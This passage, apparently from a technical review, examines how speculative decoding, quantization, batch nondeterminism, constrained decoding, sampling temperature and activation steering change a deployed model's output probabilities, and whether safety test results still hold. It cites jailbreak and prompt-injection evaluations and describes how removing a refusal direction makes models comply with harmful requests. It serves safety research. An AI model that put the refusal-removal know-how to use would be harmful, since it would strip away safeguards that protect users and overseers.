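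The researchers intervened where the two versions differed most, not at random positions. The result shows that two models can agree on almost every token and still perform very differently, so a low average error per token is weak evidence about a long solution. Disagreement was greatest near the start of responses but also appeared sporadically throughout. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes position into account in training, on the grounds that early deviations affect a long stretch of later text. It also limits the error accumulated over the response so far.

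Strict checks on the opening of a response may not be enough for agents. On AgentDojo, which tests whether an agent can complete its assigned task during a prompt injection attack, SecureSD raised average retention from 0.70 to 0.81. An agent makes many decisions, and the decisive token may be a file name or a recipient near the end of a command. Suppose a task involves 200 commands, and relaxed verification raises the chance that each one is unauthorised from 0.001 to 0.002. The share of tasks with at least one unauthorised command then rises from 18% to 33%, even if every message begins exactly as the target model would have begun it.

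## Quantization and the arithmetic of deployment

Quantization, like relaxed verification, changes token probabilities, but only as a side effect of saving memory. Ordinary rounding in a processor's arithmetic also changes them slightly, even when the provider has modified nothing.

Each of a model's weights usually takes up 16 bits. The simplest 4-bit method divides the weights into groups of, say, 64 and rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced values. If the values in a group are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Storing a scale and offset for each group brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods, use sample text to adjust the rounding so that the network's outputs change less. Providers can also quantize the *KV cache*, the vectors that the network stores for each earlier token and uses at every later step.

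### Exact weights, unbiased estimates and stable scores

Bit-exact compression can't round the weights. DFloat11, which Zhang and colleagues offer as an alternative to quantization, gives shorter codes to the most common exponents (an exponent sets a number's order of magnitude). A weight then takes about 11 bits on average, and the software restores the original 16 bits before using it. The token probabilities can't change as long as the rest of the arithmetic stays the same.

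An unbiased quantizer loses information, but its errors average to zero. *Stochastic rounding*, for example, turns 2.3 into 3 with probability 0.3 and into 2 with probability 0.7, so the average is still 2.3. Rounding to the nearest whole number would always give 2.

TurboQuant, Zandieh and colleagues' method, is designed to give unbiased estimates of the inner products between the current token's vector and the stored ones. It first rotates each stored vector at random, which tends to spread its length evenly over the coordinates, and then rounds each coordinate to one of a few levels. Used alone, this gives biased estimates because the rounded vectors are too short. The paper's error figures imply that inner products would average 64% of their true value with one bit per coordinate and 99% with four. TurboQuant therefore reserves one bit for a second step, QJL, which stores only the signs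 of random projections of the remaining error. The estimated inner product then equals the true one when averaged over the random choices.

The paper's claim of "quality neutrality" at 3.5 bits is based on unchanged scores on particular benchmarks. It doesn't follow from the proof about inner products.

### Why unbiased scores give biased probabilities

Suppose an unwanted token's score is 5 below that of its only rival. Softmax gives it a probability of $1/(1+e^5)=0.0067$. If noise changes the gap by +1 or −1 with equal probability, the token's probability is 0.0180 when the gap shrinks to 4 and 0.0025 when it grows to 6, for an average of 0.0102. Noise that averages zero has therefore made the token about 50% more likely.

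This happens because a rare token's probability grows exponentially with its score, so an increase in the score adds more than an equal decrease takes away. For two tokens and noise with a small standard deviation $s$, the average probability changes by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,p(1-p)(1-2p).$$

Tokens with a probability below one half become more likely and the others less likely, much as they would at a slightly higher temperature. The bias shrinks with the square of the noise, so with noise of ±0.1 instead of ±1, the unwanted token becomes only 0.5% more likely.

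In TurboQuant, the bias enters well before the final softmax. Attention applies its own softmax to the inner products to decide how much weight each earlier token gets. Because softmax is nonlinear, unbiased estimates of the inner products give biased attention weights, and later layers apply further nonlinear steps to the result.

### One rounding pattern for every step

Averaging over random choices raises the same problem in quantization as it does with a fixed watermark key. *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* (2026) points out that TurboQuant uses one fixed random rotation rather than a new one for each vector. Users therefore see the errors of that rotation, not the average over all rotations. The same is true of weights, since even stochastic rounding happens only once, before the model ships.

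Suppose the unwanted token above is possible at each of 100 steps, always with a true gap of 5. The chance that it appears at least once depends on whether the error changes between steps:

| Error in the gap | Chance of at least one appearance |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| +1 or −1, drawn again at every step | 64% |
| The gap is always 4 | 84% |
| The gap is always 6 | 22% |

If a fixed pattern is equally likely to give either of the last two cases, the average is 53%, but each user gets only one of the two cases. Real errors depend on the context, so they usually fall somewhere between completely fixed and drawn anew each time.

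A quantized model's rounding error is fixed, but unlike a model with a repeated watermark seed, it still uses fresh random numbers, so its responses are independent of one another. They come from the wrong distribution, but a tester who samples enough of them from one build will measure that build's true refusal rate.

### Stable accuracy and changed answers

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After quantization, it gets 40 of those wrong and answers 40 it previously missed correctly. Its accuracy is still 70%, but 8% of its answers have flipped between right and wrong.

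*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found this pattern across many models and tasks. Accuracy stayed within 1% for most combinations, yet almost every quantization method produced a significant share of flips. Larger models usually had fewer, but even a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had roughly 3% to 8% at 4 bits. The flips probably occur mostly on questions where the original model was already unsure. Earlier work reviewed in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) found that 4-bit quantization reduced confidence most on such questions.

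Total variation distance predicts well how often a model's top token changes. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with the originals on the same text. The share of positions where the top token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation distance, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times it in 95% of cases. If the average distance is 0.05, greedy decoding would choose a different token at about 5% of positions.

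KL divergence was less reliable than total variation for comparing results from different models and texts. In 11% of such comparisons, the copy with the smaller KL divergence had more changed tokens; for total variation, the figure was 1%. Most 4-bit models made by simple rounding had a KL divergence of around 0.1 nats per token. At that rate it reaches 10 nats after 100 tokens, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to bound total variation below its maximum of 1.

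### Refusals after quantization

Studies disagree even about whether quantization makes models more or less safe. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites a 2025 audit of 66 quantized models that found no method was consistently the safest, and a 2026 study in which some models refused more after quantization.

The largest losses appear in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), which covers 51 combinations of model and format, with models of up to about 7 billion parameters. A language model judged whether each reply was a refusal. The study also counted builds that lost at least 10 percentage points of refusals while text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. Formats whose names begin with Q come from llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, and the digit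 in each name gives the approximate number of bits.

| Format | Builds | Largest change in refusals, as judged (points) | Builds with stable quality and a large loss of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 | 1 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 | 3 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 | 4 |

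The last column uses the study's main refusal measure, which doesn't always match the judge's. On that measure, AWQ lowered a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's refusals by 62 points, while the model's text became more similar to the reference answers, so a provider who checked only quality would have approved the quantized model. A second judge model agreed with the first on 90% of 11,470 replies and confirmed the large losses in every build that had them.

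Kaya looked for the cause of such changes in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using greedy decoding and simple 4-bit rounding. In one test, where each reply already began with eight tokens of a compliant answer, Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content for 24.2% of requests at 4 bits and 18.0% at 16 bits. Based on human labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4.

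Llama-3.2-3B showed no change on that test. On 400 jailbreak prompts where it wrote the whole reply itself, its compliance rate fell from 45.0% to 34.8% after quantization. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B had no significant change on either test.

Kaya used 8-bit copies to see how much the labels change when quantization has almost no effect on the probabilities. In the test with a compliant opening, 3% to 10% of prompts received a different label at 8 bits, but the overall rates moved by no more than 1.2 points, which is within the range expected by chance. A single reply that switches from refusal to compliance is therefore weak evidence that a build has become less safe.

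Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors or replacing them with random noise of equal size moved behaviour by up to several points in either direction, and the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the change in behaviour, and scaling the errors scaled the change almost in proportion. So the change came from the particular rounding errors in the build.

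Neither the number of bits nor general quality predicted how much behaviour changed. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, damaged Qwen2.5-3B's predictions of ordinary text more than the other usable builds did, but left its behaviour after a compliant opening unchanged. When half the real rounding error was applied to Llama, its predictions of ordinary text were almost unaffected, but its rate of compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 percentage points.

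Both studies found little or no change with Q4_K_M. AWQ is harder to judge because Kadadekar's AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B refused 23 points less often, while Kaya's build of the same model didn't reproduce the change seen with simple rounding. The studies used different prompts, and their builds may also have differed in quality. One of Kaya's GPTQ builds was so badly damaged that Kaya excluded it. A provider therefore can't judge a build's safety by the name of its quantization method alone.

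### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

Processors round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit format that has no values between 1 and 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, and then 1, gives 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half the gap to 1.0078 and the result rounds back down.

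Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the software often chooses the split according to the *batch*, the set of requests it processes together. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that this choice explains much of the variation users see, which was commonly attributed to parallel calculations finishing in an unpredictable order. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relates, they pointed out that the programs on the processor, called *kernels*, can give identical results every time for a batch of the same shape. But the batch changes depending on who else is using the service.

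A small numerical difference can then change a token. In one case that Yuan and colleagues recorded, the top two tokens had probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91% in one run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so greedy decoding chose differently. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared responses generated alone with responses generated in changing batches. Often hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but after it almost no tokens matched at the same position.

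Higher precision prevents most of this divergence. The study by Yuan and colleagues described earlier compared 12 hardware and batch settings. On 500 mathematics problems, over 90% of a reasoning model's greedy responses differed between settings in BF16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. Accuracy varied little even in BF16, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Full 32-bit arithmetic doubles memory use and running time. Storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit arithmetic and is almost as consistent.

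With random sampling, rounding matters less than these figures suggest, but it can still change a rare token's probability by a noticeable fraction. *Beyond Reproducibility* found that scores vary by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens, and raising a rare token's score by 0.1 makes it about 10% more likely, for example increasing its probability from 0.0001 to 0.00011. However, because batches keep changing, these rounding errors tend to vary between requests, while the errors in quantized weights stay the same.

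Changing the batch seems to have a small effect on refusals. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, varied the batch under greedy decoding. In three small models, automatic scoring found changed safety labels in 0.51% of cases, but one person who reviewed 63 candidates manually confirmed only 17, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Across 15 models, automatic scoring found that 159 replies changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance.

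A further test varied the other requests in the batch. It found no overall effect, but could reliably detect only differences of about 4.7 percentage points or more. Of the 31 replies whose safety changed, 28 became less safe. This imbalance is a reason to repeat the test with more prompts, especially since the study could confirm in only 22% of cases that requests had shared a batch.

### Batch-invariant computation

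*CoRun* (2026) calls a kernel *batch-invariant* if a request's output doesn't depend on what else is in the batch or on the request's position in it. The kernels from Thinking Machines Lab achieve this by always adding numbers in the same order. In Kadadekar's batch study, the labels of 22 of 55 suspect replies changed with vLLM's standard kernels, and none changed with its batch-invariant ones.

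Making output repeatable slows inference by an amount that depends on the implementation. Thinking Machines Lab reported that matrix multiplication became about 20% slower, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). Gond and colleagues measured a 63% slowdown for one such operation. In their test of a whole system, a single request that needed repeatable output forced ten others onto the slower kernels, and total throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

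Newer systems add much less overhead. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast kernels and holds constant only the settings that would otherwise depend on the batch. *BlockLock* (2026) holds the shape of the batch constant instead.

| Method | Cost compared with standard serving |
|---|---|
| Built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang, as measured by Xin and colleagues | 1.67 to 10.3 times the time per token |
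| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the time per token |
| *BlockLock* in vLLM | 5.4% to 6.9% more time |
| *LLM-42*, which rechecks tokens and goes back if they differ | Grows with the share of requests that need repeatable output |

Batch invariance makes outputs repeatable but doesn't make them more accurate. Xin and colleagues ran the 1,319 problems of GSM8K at three levels of load. With standard settings, the load changed the final answer to 33 problems for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and 16 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but each model's accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points. With Detent and fixed settings, the load changed nothing, and accuracy was about the same.

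The guarantee also covers only one deployment, so Detent's outputs can change if the provider uses a different number of processors or retunes the settings for new traffic. And a quantized model with batch-invariant kernels will repeat its rounding errors exactly.

### Faults on Anthropic's servers

Software faults can change the probabilities far more than rounding does. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers. InfoQ (2025) summarises Anthropic's account:

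- A routing error related to the length of the context affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31.
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted the output of three models for between four days and just over a week.
- A compiler fault in an approximate version of top-k truncation affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The top-k fault could alter refusals through a mistake in a single step, although InfoQ doesn't report any such effect. In the earlier example with "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well", wrongly discarding "Sorry" would raise the probability of "Sure" from 0.3 to 0.75. A proof about the sampling method wouldn't reveal such a fault, because the software isn't running the method the proof describes.

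The faults were hard to find because each produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problems as resolved on September 17, more than three weeks after the output corruption began. Intermittent faults are also hard to detect with safety tests. Suppose a fault affects 16% of requests and doubles their rate of harmful answers from 1% to 2%. The overall rate rises only to 1.16%, and a tester would need about 65,000 responses from before the fault and another 65,000 from while it was active to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

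## Steering and constraints applied one token at a time

Many programs need a model's output in a fixed form, such as a JSON file or a database query. To guarantee the form, serving software can *mask* tokens, giving a probability of zero to any token that can't lead to a valid output. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their total, $\alpha$, so they sum to one again.

Every finished output then obeys the rule. But the outputs don't have the probabilities they would have under *conditioning* on the rule, where the model writes freely and the software keeps only the valid outputs.

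### Masking and conditioning

Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*. A model writes three binary digits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and the string must contain exactly one 1. Three of the eight equally likely strings satisfy this rule, so conditioning on it gives each of them a probability of 1/3.

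Masking removes nothing at the first digit, because both 0 and 1 can still lead to a valid string. Half the outputs therefore start with 1, and the mask forces all of these to continue as 100.

| String | Ordinary sampling | Conditioning | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| The five invalid strings together | 5/8 | 0 | 0 |

The two procedures differ because masking renormalises at every step and conditioning only once. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, show that masking gives a valid output $y$ the probability

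$$Q(y)=\frac{P(y)}{\prod_t \alpha_t},$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$. In the string 100, the mask forces the second and third digits, so $\alpha$ is 1/2 twice and the probability rises fourfold. In 001 it forces only the last digit, and the probability doubles. Conditioning multiplies every valid string by the same 8/3. Masking therefore favours the outputs in which it had to override the model most.

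To condition correctly one token at a time, the software would have to look ahead:

$$P(v\mid\text{rule})\;\propto\; P(v)\,h(v).$$

Here $h(v)$ is the probability that the model, generating without constraints after token $v$, would finish with a valid output. In the example, $h$ is 1/2 after a first digit of 0 and 1/4 after a 1, which gives the two digits their correct probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Masking in effect sets $h$ to 1 for every allowed token. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves that masking and conditioning agree at a given step only if $h$ is the same for all allowed tokens. It also proves that the KL divergence between the two distributions at that step is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest $h$ to the smallest.

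Masking never lowers the probability of a valid output, since each $\alpha_t$ is at most 1. The total variation distance between the masked model and the reference model therefore equals the probability that the reference model breaks the rule. The same is true of conditioning. If a model already writes valid JSON 99% of the time for a given prompt, masking and conditioning each change the rate of any event by at most one percentage point, and the rates they produce differ from each other by at most one point too.

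This assumes that the mask is correct. A single token can contain part of a keyword or several symbols at once, so it is hard to work out which tokens to allow. In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) present a tool that does this in 5 to 32 milliseconds per token. They also found that some existing tools mask tokens they should allow.

### A filter for harmful responses

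The gap can be large when the rule concerns safety. Suppose that "Sure" opens 20% of a model's responses to some prompt and that 90% of those are harmful. Of the responses with other openings, 5% are harmful. The harmless responses then make up $0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.95=0.78$ of the total, and conditioning on harmlessness gives "Sure" a probability of

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.1}{0.78}\approx 2.6\%.$$

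Now suppose a filter blocks a token only when it leaves no harmless continuation. The model could decline or give general advice after "Sure", so the filter allows the word, and 20% of responses still begin with it.

If the filter is perfect, none of these responses is harmful. But nine in ten would have been harmful without it, so the filter has to divert them at some point. It may do so only after the model has written nearly all of a set of dangerous instructions, just short of what counts as harmful. With conditioning, such nearly harmful responses are no more common, relative to other harmless responses, than in the reference model.

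Software that can judge complete responses can condition the model exactly on being harmless by discarding each harmful response and generating another until one passes. This method, called *rejection sampling*, takes $1/Z$ attempts on average, where $Z$ is the share of responses that pass, as Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. That is 1.3 attempts in this example, but 1,000 against a jailbreak that makes 99.9% of responses harmful. The user also can't see any of the response until the software has judged all of it.

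### Measured gaps in structured output

Exact speculative decoding doesn't remove the gap, because it reproduces the target distribution it is given, which is the masked distribution when a mask is applied. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for 33 combinations of models and grammars in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*. The samples were always within a total variation distance of 0.007 of the masked distribution.

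The distance between masking and conditioning was often much larger. The distance was between 0.17 and 0.68 with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs. For strings of balanced brackets, it was 0.996, close to the maximum of 1. The bracket task is an extreme case because the model on its own would write a valid string only about once in ten million attempts.

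Masking can also lower accuracy, and its difference from conditioning is not always the cause. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve $3(2x-1)=81$ and return a JSON object containing only the answer. It answered 27 with masking, but gave the correct answer, 14, when it first wrote an unconstrained draft and then filled in the JSON with that draft in its context. On the GSM8K maths problems, writing a draft first raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0%. Across six models and four datasets, it raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%.

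Conditioning on the format would probably not have fixed the equation example, because the format has no room for working and a model conditioned on it would also have to answer immediately. The draft provides room for working and makes the required format more likely before the mask applies.

### Temperature for tokens and for whole responses

Temperature sampling also renormalises at every step, with a similar result. At a temperature of 0.25, the software raises each next-token probability to the fourth power and rescales. This differs from raising the probability of each whole response to the fourth power and rescaling once. Karan and Du (2025) prove this in *Reasoning with Sampling* and say it is a common misconception that the two are the same.

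Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, illustrate the difference with a model that has to add 2 and 2. The model starts by planning with probability 0.4 and by guessing with probability 0.6. It answers correctly 95% of the time after a plan and 55% of the time after a guess.

| Response | Temperature 1 | Each token at temperature 0.25 | Whole responses to the fourth power |
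|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, right answer | 0.38 | 0.165 | 0.55 |
| Plan, wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Guess, right answer | 0.33 | 0.577 | 0.31 |
| Guess, wrong answer | 0.27 | 0.258 | 0.14 |

Sharpening the probabilities of each token separately makes the model guess 83.5% of the time, because guessing is the more likely first step. Sharpening the probabilities of whole responses makes planning slightly more likely than guessing, because the single most likely response starts with a plan. The model answers correctly 74% of the time with token-level sharpening and 86% with response-level sharpening.

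Token-level sharpening with power $\gamma$ gives a first token the weight $\big(\sum_y P(y)\big)^{\gamma}$, summing over all responses $y$ that begin with that token. Sharpening whole responses gives it the weight $\sum_y P(y)^{\gamma}$, which, for the same total probability, is larger when a few likely responses account for most of it. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the two methods agree only if the product of the rescaling factors along a response is the same for every response.

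Sharpening whole responses isn't necessarily safer than sharpening one token at a time. Suppose a model refuses 60% of the time, spread evenly over 100 wordings that share a first token, and otherwise complies with one stock reply that starts differently. Sampling each token at a temperature of 0.25 raises the refusal rate to 84%, because the first token determines whether the model refuses. Sharpening whole responses to the same degree makes refusals almost disappear, because each wording has a probability of only 0.006 and the stock reply has 0.4. Ji and colleagues warn that their method could sharpen a model's hazardous behaviour as effectively as its reasoning.

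Sampling from the sharpened distribution over whole responses takes a lot of computation. Karan and Du's method repeatedly regenerates the text from a random position onwards, then accepts or rejects the new version based on both versions' probabilities. With enough repetitions, the samples follow the sharpened distribution. In their main setting, the method generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

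Ji and colleagues instead multiply each token's sharpened probability by a factor that accounts for what may follow it. They estimate this factor by generating eight short continuations for each of the eight most likely tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the MATH500 benchmark, the slower method took 2.5 minutes per problem and reached 74.8% accuracy, while theirs took 0.22 minutes and reached 75.8%. Low temperature alone reached 69.0%, and ordinary sampling reached 49.6%.

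### Corrections that look ahead

The factor used by Ji and colleagues and the completion probability $h$ are both examples of a *value function*, which gives the average score of the responses the model would write after a given beginning. For a safety rule, a harmless response scores 1 and a harmful one 0, so the value is the probability that the response will be harmless, which is 0.1 after "Sure" and 0.95 after other openings. Multiplying the token probabilities by these values and rescaling gives "Sure" the correct probability of 2.6%.

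Computing such values exactly is usually impractical. Nie and colleagues prove that for general grammars the computation is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Practical methods therefore estimate the values or correct for not having them.

*Grammar-aligned decoding* aims to sample from the model's distribution conditioned on the whole response satisfying the grammar. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes the best-known algorithm for this, ASAp, which starts by overestimating the chance of a valid completion and lowers the estimate whenever a sample reaches a dead end. The estimates improve with more samples, so early and late responses come from different distributions.

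Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, found that ASAp can take too long to be useful. On 11 of 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas, ASAp was further from the conditioned distribution than plain masking after 100 samples per grammar. It took 16.6 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking. On a full grammar for database queries, a single output took about 84 minutes.

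Their alternative, SHIM, trains a small model once for each grammar, using 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the language model, each labelled as valid or invalid. The small model predicts the chance of a valid completion from the parser's current state and the next token. On the bit-vector grammars, SHIM's KL divergence from the conditioned distribution was four to five times lower than that of masking, and every version took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. SHIM keeps the mask, so its outputs still obey the grammar, but their probabilities are not guaranteed to be right. For one of the database queries, masking alone was closer to the conditioned distribution.

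*Sequential Monte Carlo* generates several partial responses, called particles, in parallel. Loula and colleagues extend each particle with masking and multiply its weight by $\alpha$ at every step. From time to time, they resample the particles in proportion to their weights, which copies promising ones and removes others. In the binary example, masking produces 100 with probability 1/2 and weight 1/4, and 001 with probability 1/4 and weight 1/2, so the products of probability and weight are equal, as they should be.

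The result approaches the conditioned distribution as the number of particles grows, but a single particle gets no correction. Loula and colleagues used the method for code, database queries, planning goals and molecules, adding checks such as running the partial code. Small open models then outperformed models more than eight times their size. *Power-SMC* (2026) applies similar weights to the temperature problem. Particles from the same run often share a beginning, so they don't count as independent responses.

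Better look-ahead reduces the number of particles needed. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that the choice of look-ahead function affects how much the weights vary but not the target distribution. Dang and colleagues build theirs from a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text for which they can calculate completion probabilities exactly. The table gives the share of database queries that returned the right result:

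| Method | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles | Time per token compared with no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 times |
| Masking with a limit on length | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% | 1.10 times |
| Hidden Markov look-ahead | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 3.1 times |

The times come from a different task, function calling, where larger hidden Markov models took up to 10.2 times as long. The second method blocks any token that would make it impossible to finish within the length limit. Ordinary masking lacks this check, and with four particles 95.3% of its JSON function calls were complete and valid, compared with 100% for the other two methods.

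Small errors in a learned value function can also add up over long outputs. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, consider a model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability under a rule that forbids c. Correct conditioning makes a and b equally likely. If the learned value is 10% too high after every a, the probability of a rises to 52.4%. The total variation distance from the correct distribution is then about 0.19 after 100 letters and 0.55 after 1,000, which fits their proof that it grows with the square root of the length.

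Their remedy, VGB, sometimes erases the last token and tries again, with probabilities that depend on the estimated values. If the software can score finished responses correctly, the long-run proportions of these responses are exactly right even when the values of partial responses are wrong. For a broad class of errors, accuracy doesn't get worse as responses get longer. VGB needs extra steps because it has to run long enough to approach those proportions.

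A provider can also retrain the model so that its output needs less correction from the mask. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning and reports an average gain of 9.8 points for greedy decoding with a grammar, with no extra computation per response. But the retrained model has different probabilities even before masking, so safety tests of the original model don't cover it.

### Steering through activations

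*Activation steering* changes a model's behaviour by altering its *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. It typically adds the same vector to the activations at every step. A developer can compute the vector by subtracting the model's average activations on one kind of prompt from those on another, and then choose how strongly to apply it. The vector shifts the probabilities of all tokens by amounts that depend on the context but, unlike a mask, doesn't rule any out.

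Steering can change whether a model refuses a request. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that each of 13 open chat models had a single direction in its activations that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In the same year, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues steered the small model Phi-3 Mini towards refusing. It became more resistant to jailbreaks, but its scores on general benchmarks fell.

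A vector meant for something else, such as a friendlier tone, could overlap with the refusal direction. To limit side effects, a developer might choose a strength that keeps the average KL divergence per token small. By Pinsker's inequality, this also limits the change in whole responses, but only for the prompts on which the developer measured it. Even an average of 0.0001 nats per token over 200 tokens allows the rate of any event to change by up to ten percentage points.

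The average can also hide a change at the opening token. If steering doubles the chance of a compliant opening from 0.1 to 0.2 and changes nothing else in a 200-token response, the average is only about 0.0002 nats per token.

The vector is applied at every step, so small effects in the same direction can also build up over a long output. If it raises the probability of the end token from 0.001 to 0.002 throughout a response, the divergence is about 0.0004 nats per token, but the average response shrinks from 1,000 tokens to 500. A reasoning model steered this way would have half as many tokens, on average, to work through a problem or notice a mistake.

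## Which safety test results carry over to the deployed system

A *safety certificate* is an upper bound $\varepsilon$ on the probability that a response is harmful, for a given mix of prompts. Testers usually obtain one by sampling. If $n$ independent responses include no harmful ones, the harmful rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A bound of one in a million therefore requires about three million responses with no harmful ones.

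Such a certificate covers the system that produced the responses. If the provider then adds a watermark, speculative decoding or quantization, the bound may still hold in full, weaken or become useless.

### Bounds under each guarantee

Suppose tests show that the reference model's harmful rate is at most one in a million. The table gives the highest rate the deployed system could then have.

| Deployed system | Highest possible harmful rate |
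|---|---|
| Exact speculative decoding with fresh random numbers | 1 in a million |
| Watermark with the single-response guarantee, averaged over keys | 1 in a million |
| The same watermark under the key in use | Above 1 in 10,000 for at most 1% of keys |
| Best of four independent responses | 4 in a million |
| KL divergence of 0.01 nats per response | About 1 in 640 |
| Total variation distance of 0.001 between responses | About 1 in 1,000 |
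| Watermark with only the per-token guarantee and repeated seeds | 1 in 10 in the example below |

Exact speculative decoding preserves the probability of every response, so the one-in-a-million bound on the harmful rate still holds. A watermark with the single-response guarantee preserves the bound only on average over keys. At most 1% of keys can then have a harmful rate above one in 10,000, because a larger share would push the average above one in a million, but the provider's own key could be among them.

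Unlike the single-response guarantee, the multi-response guarantee also preserves bounds on the probability of events that involve several responses, such as an agent issuing at least one unauthorised command in 200 calls.

The total variation distance limits how far any rate can rise:

$$Q(B)\le P(B)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Here $B$ is the harmful event, $P$ the tested model and $Q$ the deployed system. With a distance of 0.001, the bound is 0.000001 + 0.001, or about one in a thousand. Nearly all of it comes from the distance, so most of the three million test responses were unnecessary. A certificate of one in 100,000 would have given almost the same bound. The same distance matters little for common events. If the tested model refuses 95% of the time, the deployed system's refusal rate can't be below 94.9%.

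For rare harms, we need to bound the ratio of probabilities instead. If no response is more than $M$ times as likely in the deployed system as in the tested one, then the deployed system's probability of a harmful response, $Q(B)$, is at most $M$ times the tested system's, $P(B)$. Rejection sampling has $M=1/Z$, where $Z$ is again the share of responses that pass, so the earlier filter with $Z=0.78$ can raise a probability of one in a million to at most 1.28 in a million. Choosing the best of four independent responses gives $M=4$, because the system can return a harmful response only if at least one of the four candidates is harmful, which has probability at most $4P(B)$.

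Limits on how much each token's probability can increase multiply over the response. The lenient form of relaxed verification described earlier allows each token up to 1/0.75 times its target probability. For a 50-token response, this allows up to 1.8 million times the target probability, which makes the bound useless. Quantization bounds also grow too quickly. If rounding changed every score by at most 0.05, no token's probability could rise by more than about 10.5%, but the probability of a 100-token response could rise by a factor of up to 22,000.

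The KL divergence falls between the two measures because it depends on ratios but averages them. Sorting responses into harmful and harmless can't increase the divergence, so the harmful rate $q$ must satisfy

$$q\ln\frac{q}{\varepsilon}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-\varepsilon}\le D(Q\|P).$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million and a divergence of 0.01, averaged over the deployed system's responses, $q$ is at most about 0.0016. If the tester averages over the reference model's responses instead, the same divergence allows $q$ to be as high as about 0.01.

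The per-token guarantee gives almost no protection when seeds repeat. In the earlier two-step example, a shared seed could raise the rate of a dangerous detail from 1% to 10%. If the answer required six steps instead of two, the rate could rise from one in a million to one in ten.

### How reused seeds shrink a test

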